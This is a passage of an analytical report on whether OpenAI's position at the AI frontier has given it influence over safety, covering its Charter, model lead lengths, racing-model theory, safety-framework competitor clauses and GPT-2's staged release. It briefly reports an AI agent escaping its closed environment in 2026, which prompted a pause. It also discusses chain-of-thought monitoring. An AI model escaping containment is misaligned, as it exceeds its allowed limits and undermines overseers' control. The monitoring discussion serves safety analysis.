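# How much influence over AI safety OpenAI has gained from being at the frontier

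## The Charter's claim and how it can be tested

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) described its founding mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI the company means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has since restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement along the way. The nonprofit still kept considerable control. According to *OpenAI*, a podcast episode from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, state attorneys general rejected an earlier plan and made the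 company put its original mission ahead of profit on matters of safety and security.

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, a single page of principles for carrying out its mission. Under the heading "Technical leadership", OpenAI claimed that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal effectively with AGI's impact on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

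Read strictly, the Charter's claim makes frontier status (having one of the few most capable AI models in existence at a given time) a necessary condition for being effective. Nobody can fully refute this reading, because OpenAI never stated how much effect would be enough. A looser reading, which is easier to check, is that people who worry about AI risk will change more by building leading models than by spending the same effort on research and campaigning from outside.

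Influence was never OpenAI's only reason to build AI. The Charter also commits the company to trying to build safe AGI itself, and in 2023 the first reason OpenAI gave for developing superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was that it would lead to a much better world. But being at the frontier was supposed to be a means to an end. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes the restructuring, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. It is therefore fair to ask what being at the frontier has achieved.

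### From frontier status to safer AI

OpenAI did not explain in the Charter how being at the frontier would enable it to affect society. The full argument needs four steps.

1. Frontier status brings an organisation attention, access to decision-makers, or research material that others lack.
2. These lead other developers, governments or researchers to act differently.
3. What they do differently makes AI safer.
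4. The gain in safety is larger than the harm that comes from racing to stay at the frontier.

Later texts from the company explain how being at the frontier is supposed to help. In a February 2023 statement of its plans for AGI, OpenAI wrote that "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models". It also argued that releasing stronger systems gradually gives policymakers time to understand them and put regulation in place. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), comes close to repeating the Charter. He recalls that around 2017 the company sought far more computing power than it had planned for, believing this was the only way to be at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI".

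Pachocki gives two examples of safety progress that was closely tied to progress in capabilities. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. The other is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working towards an answer. Both examples suggest that safety research needs strong models to work on. It is less clear whether the researchers must also work for the company that owns the strongest one. If outsiders can do equally good work by renting access to models, or by using downloadable models somewhat behind the best, then frontier status adds little to research. It also adds little to a company's access to officials if they listen just as readily to academics and campaigners who have never trained a large model.

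Policy access can also fail to change what lawmakers decide. A senator may meet a chief executive and still vote as planned. Timing often helps distinguish access from influence. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer announced the company's support for four California bills that the legislature had already passed (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The announcement may have helped secure the governor's signature, but it came too late to change any legislator's vote. Among developers, the corresponding evidence against influence would be rivals who kept their old practices, or who had changed them earlier for their own reasons.

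If other developers do follow a leader, they may copy its secrecy or pace of release as closely as its safeguards. They may also copy only the visible part of a safeguard, which makes the industry look safer than it is. Critics of safety work inside AI companies similarly argue that it raises perceived safety more than actual safety, and so weakens the case for restricting the companies. If more developers published test results but their models kept causing the same kinds of incident at the same rate, that would be evidence against the idea that OpenAI's influence made AI safer.

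The Charter itself warns about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety ...", and any organisation that sets out to lead adds a competitor to that race. By September 2026 Pachocki believed that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evidence that OpenAI's releases led rivals to spend more and ship sooner would weaken the Charter's claim if this took away more time for safety work than OpenAI's safety practices added.

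OpenAI's defenders often argue that its rivals would have raced anyway, and they may be right. But if other companies would have built the same systems at about the same time, they would also have run into many of the same dangers and probably invented some of the same precautions. Defenders who assume the race would have happened without OpenAI at the frontier must therefore apply the same assumption when they credit the company with its safety practices.

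### What counts as influence

An organisation has safety influence when it helps to change what other developers, governments or researchers do about AI risk. Its counterfactual influence is the part of that change that would not have happened if the organisation had lacked frontier status. The Charter's claim depends on counterfactual influence. If OpenAI persuaded a regulator with an argument that any competent university group could have made, that would be real influence, but it would not be evidence for the technical leadership clause.

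Fame alone isn't influence over safety, because very large numbers of people can use ChatGPT without anyone handling AI risk differently as a result. Market power is closer to influence, because a company with many customers and suppliers has leverage, meaning that its position lets it get others to act differently. But a rival that cuts its prices in response to OpenAI has done nothing about risk. Leverage becomes safety influence only when somebody uses it to change how others handle AI risk and succeeds.

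The hardest distinction to maintain is between influencing others and making one's own products safer. When OpenAI shipped o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, it hid the model's chain of thought from users. Pachocki says the company wanted to keep the reasoning free of pressure to look good, so that it would stay useful for monitoring (preventing rivals from copying the model was a secondary reason). That decision was about OpenAI's own system. It may have been valuable, given how many people use the company's models, but it counts as influence over AI safety only if other developers adopted the same rule partly because of OpenAI.

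### Who caused what

The phrase "partly because of" causes most of the difficulty. Suppose a leading developer called Alder begins in March to publish tests of whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, and four rivals publish similar tests by December. The rivals may have read Alder's report and copied it. Or all five companies may have been reacting to an alarming experiment that outside scientists announced in February, and Alder's staff were the quickest. Or a law passed in January might require such tests from the following year, and Alder complied early. The publication dates would be the same in all three cases, so an observer who had only those dates couldn't tell which explanation was right.

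Suppose the observer then learns from internal emails that two of the four rivals copied Alder, while the other two were preparing for the law. Alder's safety influence is two companies. If one of those two would have copied the idea from a small research group anyway, the counterfactual influence is one company. The count would also change if Alder had helped write the law.

Statisticians have studied this problem in social networks, where it is just as hard to solve. In an example from *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), two friends, Pat and Lee, change weight at about the same time because each had recently suffered an injury. The injuries also explain their friendship, so an observer could mistake the shared change in weight for one friend's influence on the other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded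 in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that without strong assumptions, observational data generally cannot separate the effects of imitation, the tendency of similar individuals to form ties, and individuals' own traits. They also showed that a statistical association that is stronger in one direction than in the other does not establish who influenced whom.

AI companies have the same problem to a severe degree, because there are few of them, they hire from the same pool of researchers, and they face the same governments and the same news. If OpenAI moves first and others follow, that is weak evidence of its influence by itself. More specific evidence is better, such as a rival's document that cites OpenAI's, an official who names one of its models as the reason for acting, or a practice that spread where no law required it. It also helps to compare OpenAI's practices with others,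 especially those that began at organisations without a frontier model and spread just as far.

### A seat at the table

Among people who work on AI safety, the usual argument for building frontier models is that regulators take the views of major companies more seriously than those of small ones or activists, so it is better if some major companies care about safety. This argument has some merit. A developer that has already run a safeguard on a leading model can tell a legislator what it takes to run, and when one large company says it can live with a rule, its competitors find it harder to call the rule impossible. Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, makes a related argument about a "race to the top", in which a company that shows it can be careful and still compete puts pressure on the rest through customers, recruits and regulators. Defenders add that safety-minded employees inside a leading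 lab at least know what is happening there and can speak out if it becomes reckless.

The objection is that outsiders often cannot tell an organisation that wants power in order to make AI safe from one that just wants power. For long stretches, both will raise a great deal of money, recruit the best people, court officials and keep some of their research secret, so outsiders have reason to be wary of both. People resist what looks like a bid for control, and they may distrust safety proposals from a powerful company that they would trust more from a weaker one. Some critics go further and expect the company to use its influence to exclude others from decisions about AI, by arguing that only insiders understand the technology and that strict rules would give foreign rivals an advantage.

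Almost any effective group seeks some power, as even people who press this objection tend to admit, and a company with mixed motives can still help to pass a good law. Motive matters mainly for predicting what the company will do when safety conflicts with its own position, so the useful evidence comes from such conflicts. OpenAI says it faced one in September 2026, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped its closed environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If that is accurate, it is evidence of sincerity. It also points to a weakness in the strategy, because a company whose leverage comes from being at the frontier loses some of it whenever it slows down alone.

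### How OpenAI restated its strategy in 2026

In April 2026, *Our principles*, by OpenAI's chief executive (Altman, 2026), restated the company's strategy under five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits the Charter's technical leadership clause and has no equivalent. Altman writes that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone" and gives the example of models that make it easier to create a new pathogen, which a whole society has to prepare for. The document keeps one part of the older reasoning, "iterative deployment", which means releasing each level of capability so that society can adjust to it. Altman traces this practice back to the release of the early language model GPT-2.

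The explanation for the company's spending has also changed. Altman attributes the huge purchases of computing power to a belief in universal prosperity, while Pachocki, writing less than five months later, attributed the decisions of 2017 to the wish to be at the frontier and have influence. In *OpenAI redefines its mission*, the German technology site heise noted a wider shift away from the Charter's concerns and a new emphasis on economic benefits. Altman concedes that the company has far more influence in the world than it used to and promises to be open about any change to its principles and the reasons for it, but *Our principles* does not mention the Charter.

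The Charter was still on OpenAI's website two months after Altman's text appeared, but by June the company was using its public policy agenda to name the five new principles as the guide to how it builds AI and deals with governments (OpenAI, 2026). Pachocki's essay shows that the old argument is also still made inside the company. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves AI because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier.

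Lehane writes in his article that "technical work inside individual labs will not be enough", which is almost the reverse of the Charter's line. The two are logically consistent, since advocacy without a leading model may be insufficient, and so may a leading model without shared rules. But Lehane's emphasis makes the Charter's claim more demanding. If safety depends on standards that bind every leading developer, then being at the frontier is valuable for safety to the extent that it helps bring those standards about.

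On 30 November 2026 OpenAI asked for such standards directly in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Brockman write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and propose that the leading labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind. As Constantin pointed out, they do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

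## How long OpenAI's leads lasted and what a short lead can buy

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no rival matched it for almost a year. OpenAI has not had as long a lead since. A lead here means the time between one developer's best model and a rival's model of equal capability. OpenAI's Charter requires only that the company be on the cutting edge, which it can do without being first. But many of the benefits people hope for from frontier status, such as time for careful testing or the power to set terms for competitors, depend on being well ahead.

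### How to measure a lead

Tests that were hard for AI models in 2023 are often useless for comparing those of 2026, because the newer models all get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore combines scores from many tests, or benchmarks, into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, its researchers fit an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for a model at each point on the scale. Easy benchmarks help rank the weaker models and hard ones help rank the stronger, and the researchers can put all the models on the same scale because some have taken both kinds.

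On this index GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from then until June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

The seven-week figure understates how long OpenAI stayed ahead as a company, because Epoch counts a new lead even when a developer overtakes its own model. The small reasoning model o1-mini lost first place to OpenAI's o1 after 96 days, and GPT-5 lost it to GPT-5 Pro after 61 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as having changed hands 17 times, but in several of those changes one OpenAI model replaced another. In Epoch's data, OpenAI had the top model from September 2024 to November 2025, except for about three weeks in the spring of 2025 when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead.

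The table below shows the time between the release of each OpenAI model and that of the first rival model to match it. The last row uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, because Epoch's figures stop in June 2026.

| OpenAI model | Release | First rival to match it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | No score available | Unknown |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 11.6 months |
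| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 3.2 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3.4 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (0.3 points lower) | 1.5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, already out | None |

GPT-3 has no figure because Epoch's public index leaves out models from before 2023, which have few test results. Epoch's researchers think those models are unlikely to have had long leads, but they say the scores they estimated for them are highly uncertain.

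The decimals in the table are more precise than the data justify. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, with an uncertainty range of about 147 to 156. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, so seven weeks of progress is roughly two points, far less than the width of that range. Only 69 days after o1's release, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1's score. If that counts as a tie, o1's lead lasted a little over two months.

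Leads are also hard to measure because release dates partly reflect how long each company waits before releasing a model. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in between with a lower score than o3 later got, so OpenAI may well have had the better model internally during the weeks when it was publicly behind. Release dates can also make OpenAI's lead look larger than it was. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

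Head-to-head votes avoid the problem of tests that become too easy. People choose the better of two models' outputs, and a formula turns the wins and losses into Elo ratings. Artificial Analysis uses this method, with human graders, to compare how well models build interactive 3D scenes. On 10 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led that ranking with 1,271 points, and EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives its uncertainty range as 1,246 to 1,297. A week later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 1,318 points. Under the standard Elo formula, a gap of 47 points means that graders would prefer the higher-rated model's scene about 57 times in 100. The top model's lead can be that small, and the skill being judged may have little to do with the capabilities that make a model dangerous.

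### First place in the autumn of 2026

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). According to a Chinese news report, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026), Altman called it the best in the world at computer use, professional work, scientific research, programming and cybersecurity, and it beat Claude Fable 5.1 across the board in OpenAI's own tests. In independent tests, however, it scored 61, the same as OpenAI's previous flagship and five points below Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

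Later that month Artificial Analysis changed some of its tests, and the two models tied at 53. Google's Gemini 4 Argon joined them on 30 September, 27 days after Astra's release, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). On 27 October Artificial Analysis introduced a more thoroughly revised index, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 and GPT-6 Astra had 57. A day later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with 59, as reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). By mid-November Claude Fable 5.2 was first, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

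In about eleven weeks, first place went from Anthropic to a tie, back to Anthropic, then to Google, and then to Anthropic again. OpenAI shared the lead for part of that time but did not hold it alone at any of these points. Both Google models were open only to selected users when they reached the top, so whether Google led at all depends on whether to count models that most people can't use.

Changes to the index also affected the ranking. Artificial Analysis used four versions of it between 3 September and 27 October, and OpenAI drew level in September because of new tests, without releasing a new model. Other testers got a different order. On 26 November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and law, but described it as poor at software engineering. When several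 companies are this close, most of them can find a test that ranks them first. OpenAI is still at the frontier by any reasonable standard, but it no longer has a clear lead.

In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, Altman predicted on Reddit that OpenAI would keep producing better models but would have less of a lead than in previous years.

### What a lead is worth in theory

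*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how cautious a leader can be and still win. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

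A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, and everybody gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D, the second team can still win by cutting its own safety to just under s − D, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the second team. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the second team gets s(1 − e) on average. Overtaking is better for the second team only when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as D/e, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

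If e = 0.8, a leader with D = 0.2 can reach at most s = 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. With D = 0.4 it can reach s = 0.5, which lowers the chance to 50%. It needs D = 0.8 to reach complete safety.

Reducing enmity works just as well as lengthening the lead. If e fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the leader with D = 0.2 could be completely safe. Only the second team's enmity matters here, because that team decides whether to overtake. OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, which amounts to a promise of low enmity when OpenAI is behind. If rivals believed it, the race would be safer at those times.

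The danger also rises with the number of teams. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 0.8, and e is still 0.8, the average chance of disaster is two in three with two teams, three in four with three, and five in six with five. This is because the gap between the best two teams tends to shrink as more teams enter. Each new entrant, including OpenAI, adds to the danger that the Charter's strategy has to outweigh.

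More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that the chance of disaster in the same example would fall from two in three to one in two if neither of the two teams knew anyone's capability, including its own. A team that can't tell how close the race is has less reason to cut corners. By this logic, public leaderboards make the race more dangerous, although they also give outsiders their best evidence of what the models can do.

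Real AI companies don't fit several of the model's assumptions. They have no single finish line, since they release a new model every few weeks or months and earn money from models that come second. Nobody knows how to convert months into units of D. The companies also lack the full information the model assumes, because they know their own unreleased models far better than their rivals'.

The model also assumes that safety and speed trade off one for one. OpenAI rejected that idea in 2023, calling the separation of safety from capabilities "a false dichotomy" and arguing that the two often have to advance together. Some work does advance both. An AI model that follows instructions better, for example, is easier to control and easier to sell. The argument applies less to a test that delays a release by a month, and a lead is supposed to give a developer time for such tests.

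Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They compare AI companies with the organisations behind the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. In their account, staff under pressure to deliver got used to small departures from the rules that had done no harm so far, until the people urging caution had to prove that something was unsafe. Nobody deliberately chose a low level of safety. If AI companies drift in the same way, a longer lead will not by itself lead to more safety, because no one is making the calculation that the racing model describes.

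A later paper, *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020), found that racing is not always a problem. It simulated developers who could follow safety procedures or ignore them, and varied how long the race would take. When one developer could dominate the field soon, those who ignored safety won at society's expense, much as in the earlier model. When dominance was a long way off, society did better under some conditions if developers took more risks. The short race is the worrying case for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years, and it is also the case in which a lead of a few weeks helps the least.

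### Using a lead to gain time

The simplest way to use a lead is to delay the next release. After GPT-4, OpenAI could have held back its next big model for most of a year and still had the best one available. With a seven-week lead, it would lose first place after a single serious delay.

Losing first place does less damage than the racing model implies, though, because the runner-up in this market still has customers, researchers and access to officials. OpenAI slowed work on GPT-6 Astra before its release to strengthen security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The model still tied for first place within weeks of coming out. A company that only needs to be near the front can pause for weeks, and perhaps a few months, without losing the position the Charter called for. This weakens the excuse that competition leaves no time for testing.

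For some risks, the gap between closed models and downloadable ones matters more. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and cut off users who misuse it. Those safeguards do much less good once someone publishes an equally capable model that anyone can download and modify. Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also estimates that Chinese models, downloadable or not, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Hospitals, banks and software makers can use that time to prepare for the risks.

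But OpenAI probably contributed little of this time, because Anthropic and Google also have closed models at or near the top. If OpenAI had dropped out in the summer of 2026, the gap between closed and downloadable models would have been almost the same. OpenAI may even have narrowed the gap if its releases helped the followers catch up.

### Using a lead as leverage over rivals

A leader might also use its position to make others more careful, as in Anthropic's idea of a "race to the top". If this worked well, rivals would probably adjust to the leader's safety rules, but two of the leading developers have written rules that can change depending on what their rivals do.

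OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The revised text allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival's higher benchmark score is not enough to trigger the clause. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, and judge that loosening its requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

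Anthropic went further in February 2026. Axios reports that the company rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe".

Both companies were at or near the frontier when they made these changes. OpenAI revised its framework in the same week that o3 returned it to the top of Epoch's index. Anthropic made its change in the month it released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored within half a point of the best model then available. The two would have been among the companies best placed to know whether frontier status gave a company much leverage over others' safety practices, and both planned for rivals who would not follow.

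Whether Anthropic's reasoning holds up in the racing model depends on how many rivals the leader has and how closely matched they are. Take e = 0.8 and D = 0.2 again, where the leader's safety level is s = 0.25, and suppose that the leader instead commits to complete safety whatever anyone else does. A single rival can then win with a safety level of just under 0.8 and has no reason to cut further, so the chance of disaster falls from three in four to about one in five. But two equally matched rivals would race each other, both would cut safety to zero, and disaster would be certain. Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their formula. Anthropic's worry is therefore much better founded when the field is crowded, as it was by 2026.

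With a single rival, the cautious leader does worse for itself even though the world is safer. It expects 0.16 on the model's scale, compared with 0.25 if it races. A company that mainly wants to win will therefore race. OpenAI's president once said that the company's goal isn't to be the one to build AGI, and a company that means this should choose caution despite the lower expected result.

Competitor clauses have a reasonable defence. A rival in a close race benefits when OpenAI moves carefully, so the threat that OpenAI will loosen its own rules gives the rival a reason to keep its safeguards. An unconditional promise to keep those rules would remove that threat. But the conditions that make OpenAI's clause safer also weaken the threat, because a company that may respond only if the overall risk barely rises will often be unable to respond.

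OpenAI wrote its clause ten months before Anthropic did, but the dates alone can't establish that Anthropic got the idea from OpenAI. If it did, OpenAI's influence made another developer's commitments looser.

### Did OpenAI shorten its own lead?

Critics accuse OpenAI of starting the race that has since erased its lead. Their main example is ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. Anthropic began deploying Claude in March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

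The timing strongly suggests that ChatGPT led other companies to release their models sooner. It is less clear whether it also sped up their technology. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude months before ChatGPT existed, so in that case ChatGPT affected the decision to release. A success that large also attracts investment and talent, but these take time to produce better models. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT and still led for nearly a year, which shows that rivals could not catch up quickly even once they were trying hard. But the first model to overtake it came out 15 months after ChatGPT, about when a race started by ChatGPT would be expected to produce results.

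The Decoder suggests that leads may have shrunk because GPT-4 was an unusually large jump that no company has repeated, or because competition has become much fiercer since. These can both be true, and faster progress also shortens leads, because a rival needs less time to close the same gap. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. A two-point gap lasts about seven weeks at 14 points a year, but would last about 17 weeks at the six points a year that Epoch AI found for models without reasoning. GPT-4 led for 50 weeks, so faster progress explains only part of the change. The rest is presumably because rivals now start from closer behind.

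OpenAI may also bear some responsibility for the faster progress. It released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and other developers then built their own. Epoch's researchers say the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. However, they date the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI's releases. If that date is right, o1 cannot have started the acceleration, though it may well have kept it going. OpenAI's responsibility also depends heavily on how soon another company would have found the same method, which is unknown.

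OpenAI replies with its argument for gradual release. In its 2023 plans for AGI, it argued that people and institutions need to experience the benefits and drawbacks of AI systems while the stakes are still fairly low, and that a developer planning without that experience would get many things wrong. If a company kept its models secret and then released something far beyond anything the public had seen, lawmakers would have had no practice in dealing with such systems. On this view, alerting competitors was acceptable because the releases also alerted everyone else.

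The argument for gradual release is a good one against secrecy but a weaker defence of speed. Releasing in stages makes each step smaller, but the time society has to adapt depends on how much capability arrives in a year, which has roughly doubled by Epoch's figures. Since GPT-4, the steps between leading models have become smaller and more frequent. If ChatGPT and o1 contributed to this pace, they removed some of the adjustment time that gradual release was meant to provide. Releasing them may still have been worth it if the alternative was a few companies building the same systems in secret, and Anthropic's unreleased Claude shows that this was a real possibility.

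OpenAI acknowledged the danger in the same document. It listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the developments that could make the harms of continuous deployment outweigh the benefits, and said that it would then change its plans significantly. It did not say how it would recognise such a race or tell whether OpenAI was one of the causes.

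## Case histories of release decisions, from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

Developers usually announce what they are releasing and explain why, so release decisions are among the easiest parts of OpenAI's record to follow. They show who acted first and what people said at the time, but not what other developers would have done if OpenAI had decided differently. For GPT-2, some developers wrote that they were following OpenAI, and a researcher later interviewed many of the people involved.

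### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a few lines of text with several coherent paragraphs. AI researchers at the time normally published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that others could check and build on the work. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of GPT-2 but kept back the largest version, fearing that people would use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". The company called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. In May it began to call the approach staged release, which meant publishing larger versions one at a time so that people could study the effects of each before the next came out.

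*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, gives the fullest account of the decision, drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that colleagues became more worried as the model improved and began to write convincing fake news about Brexit. OpenAI also wanted practice at withholding models. The employee expected some models to be dangerous to publish within about five years, and thought researchers would not be ready to hold those back unless they started early.

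OpenAI also wanted to frame the discussion before Google did. In January 2019 Google researchers had described a related system and listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting uses, and OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish its work in the usual way. OpenAI could frame the discussion first only by having such a model early, which supports the Charter's argument for being at the frontier. In 2018 academics and OpenAI staff had already asked in a report whether researchers should sometimes delay publication. One of them told Shevlane that on this subject "talk is cheap", and that acting was harder.

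The table sets OpenAI's steps beside what others did. It gives sizes in parameters, which are the individual numbers in a model.

| 2019 | OpenAI published | What others did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | Hugging Face and the GROVER team held back their large models |
| June | | Connor Leahy announced a copy of GPT-2, then decided not to publish it |
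| August | 774 million | AI21 published only a small model; NVIDIA published code without weights; two Brown University students published a 1.5-billion model |
| September | | Salesforce published a 1.6-billion model; the GROVER team published its largest |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

Two companies said outright that they were following OpenAI. Hugging Face, which was then building a chatbot, wrote that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. A Hugging Face interviewee gave Shevlane a reason unrelated to safety, which was that the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2 that publishing first would have been unfair. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of fake news but followed its release policy out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the problem.

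The GROVER team, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, built a model that wrote fake news so that they could train another to detect it. They followed OpenAI in keeping the largest version off the internet, though they disagreed with it. They gave that version to researchers who asked by email, often after little more than a web search for the person's name. Their lead author believed that keeping such models from researchers was the greater danger, because researchers needed them to build defences.

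Bigger companies also held back language models over the following year. Google kept the weights of a chatbot private in January 2020, and Microsoft did the same with a 17-billion-parameter model a month later. The OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Microsoft had withheld its model because of the risks of text generation, and that NVIDIA had wanted to avoid bad press after OpenAI's warnings. This account is weaker evidence than the public statements from Hugging Face and AI21, because the employee had helped to create the practice and Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers at the other companies.

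### Who refused to follow

In June 2019 Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and found most of what he needed in OpenAI's published code. On a call the next day, Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, explained how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing.

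He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. The researcher argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that developers needed to get used to taking their time over releases before far more powerful systems arrived. Leahy changed his mind immediately and kept the model private, though it turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2. OpenAI had created the norm he followed, but a researcher at an organisation with no frontier model persuaded him to follow it.

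Others released models without waiting for OpenAI. On 20 August OpenAI reported that nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, although it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two days later the Brown students put a full-size model online to show how easily an attacker could do the same. In September Salesforce's researchers argued that restraint by scientists was not enough to prevent misuse and that defenders needed access. OpenAI published the full model on 5 November, and the employee admitted to Shevlane that the existence of similar models had contributed to the decision.

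Google helped undermine staged release. All of these replications ran on its cloud computers, and Leahy and the Brown students paid nothing. Google wanted to show off its chips, which for a while made models like GPT-2 easier to train than NVIDIA's did. One of the students told Shevlane that the team in charge of the free computing had asked them to publish quietly.

Shevlane judges staged release a partial success. Malicious users had to wait roughly four to seven months before they could download a model like the largest GPT-2. Companies were more likely to cooperate than universities because they review papers before publication, employ lawyers and press officers, and can tell a researcher not to publish. Academic researchers work in hundreds of separate institutions, and their careers depend on publishing. Because progress came in small steps, many of them also did not accept that GPT-2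 was new enough to need special treatment, and they took OpenAI's warning that the model was dangerous as an attempt to claim credit for a breakthrough.

OpenAI shared the unreleased versions of GPT-2 with only four outside research groups, under contracts that limited how the groups could use them. Other AI researchers had to wait for the public releases, and some complained that journalists had been able to try the model first. OpenAI might have had more allies if it had given more researchers secure access.

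The delay did produce some useful research. Cornell researchers found that 72% of people in one group considered articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A human had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI also found that automatic detectors were right only about 90 to 95% of the time, when it thought they would need to reach at least 99.9%. But by November it had seen no sign on public platforms of the disinformation it had feared.

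### Was the worry about GPT-2 misplaced?

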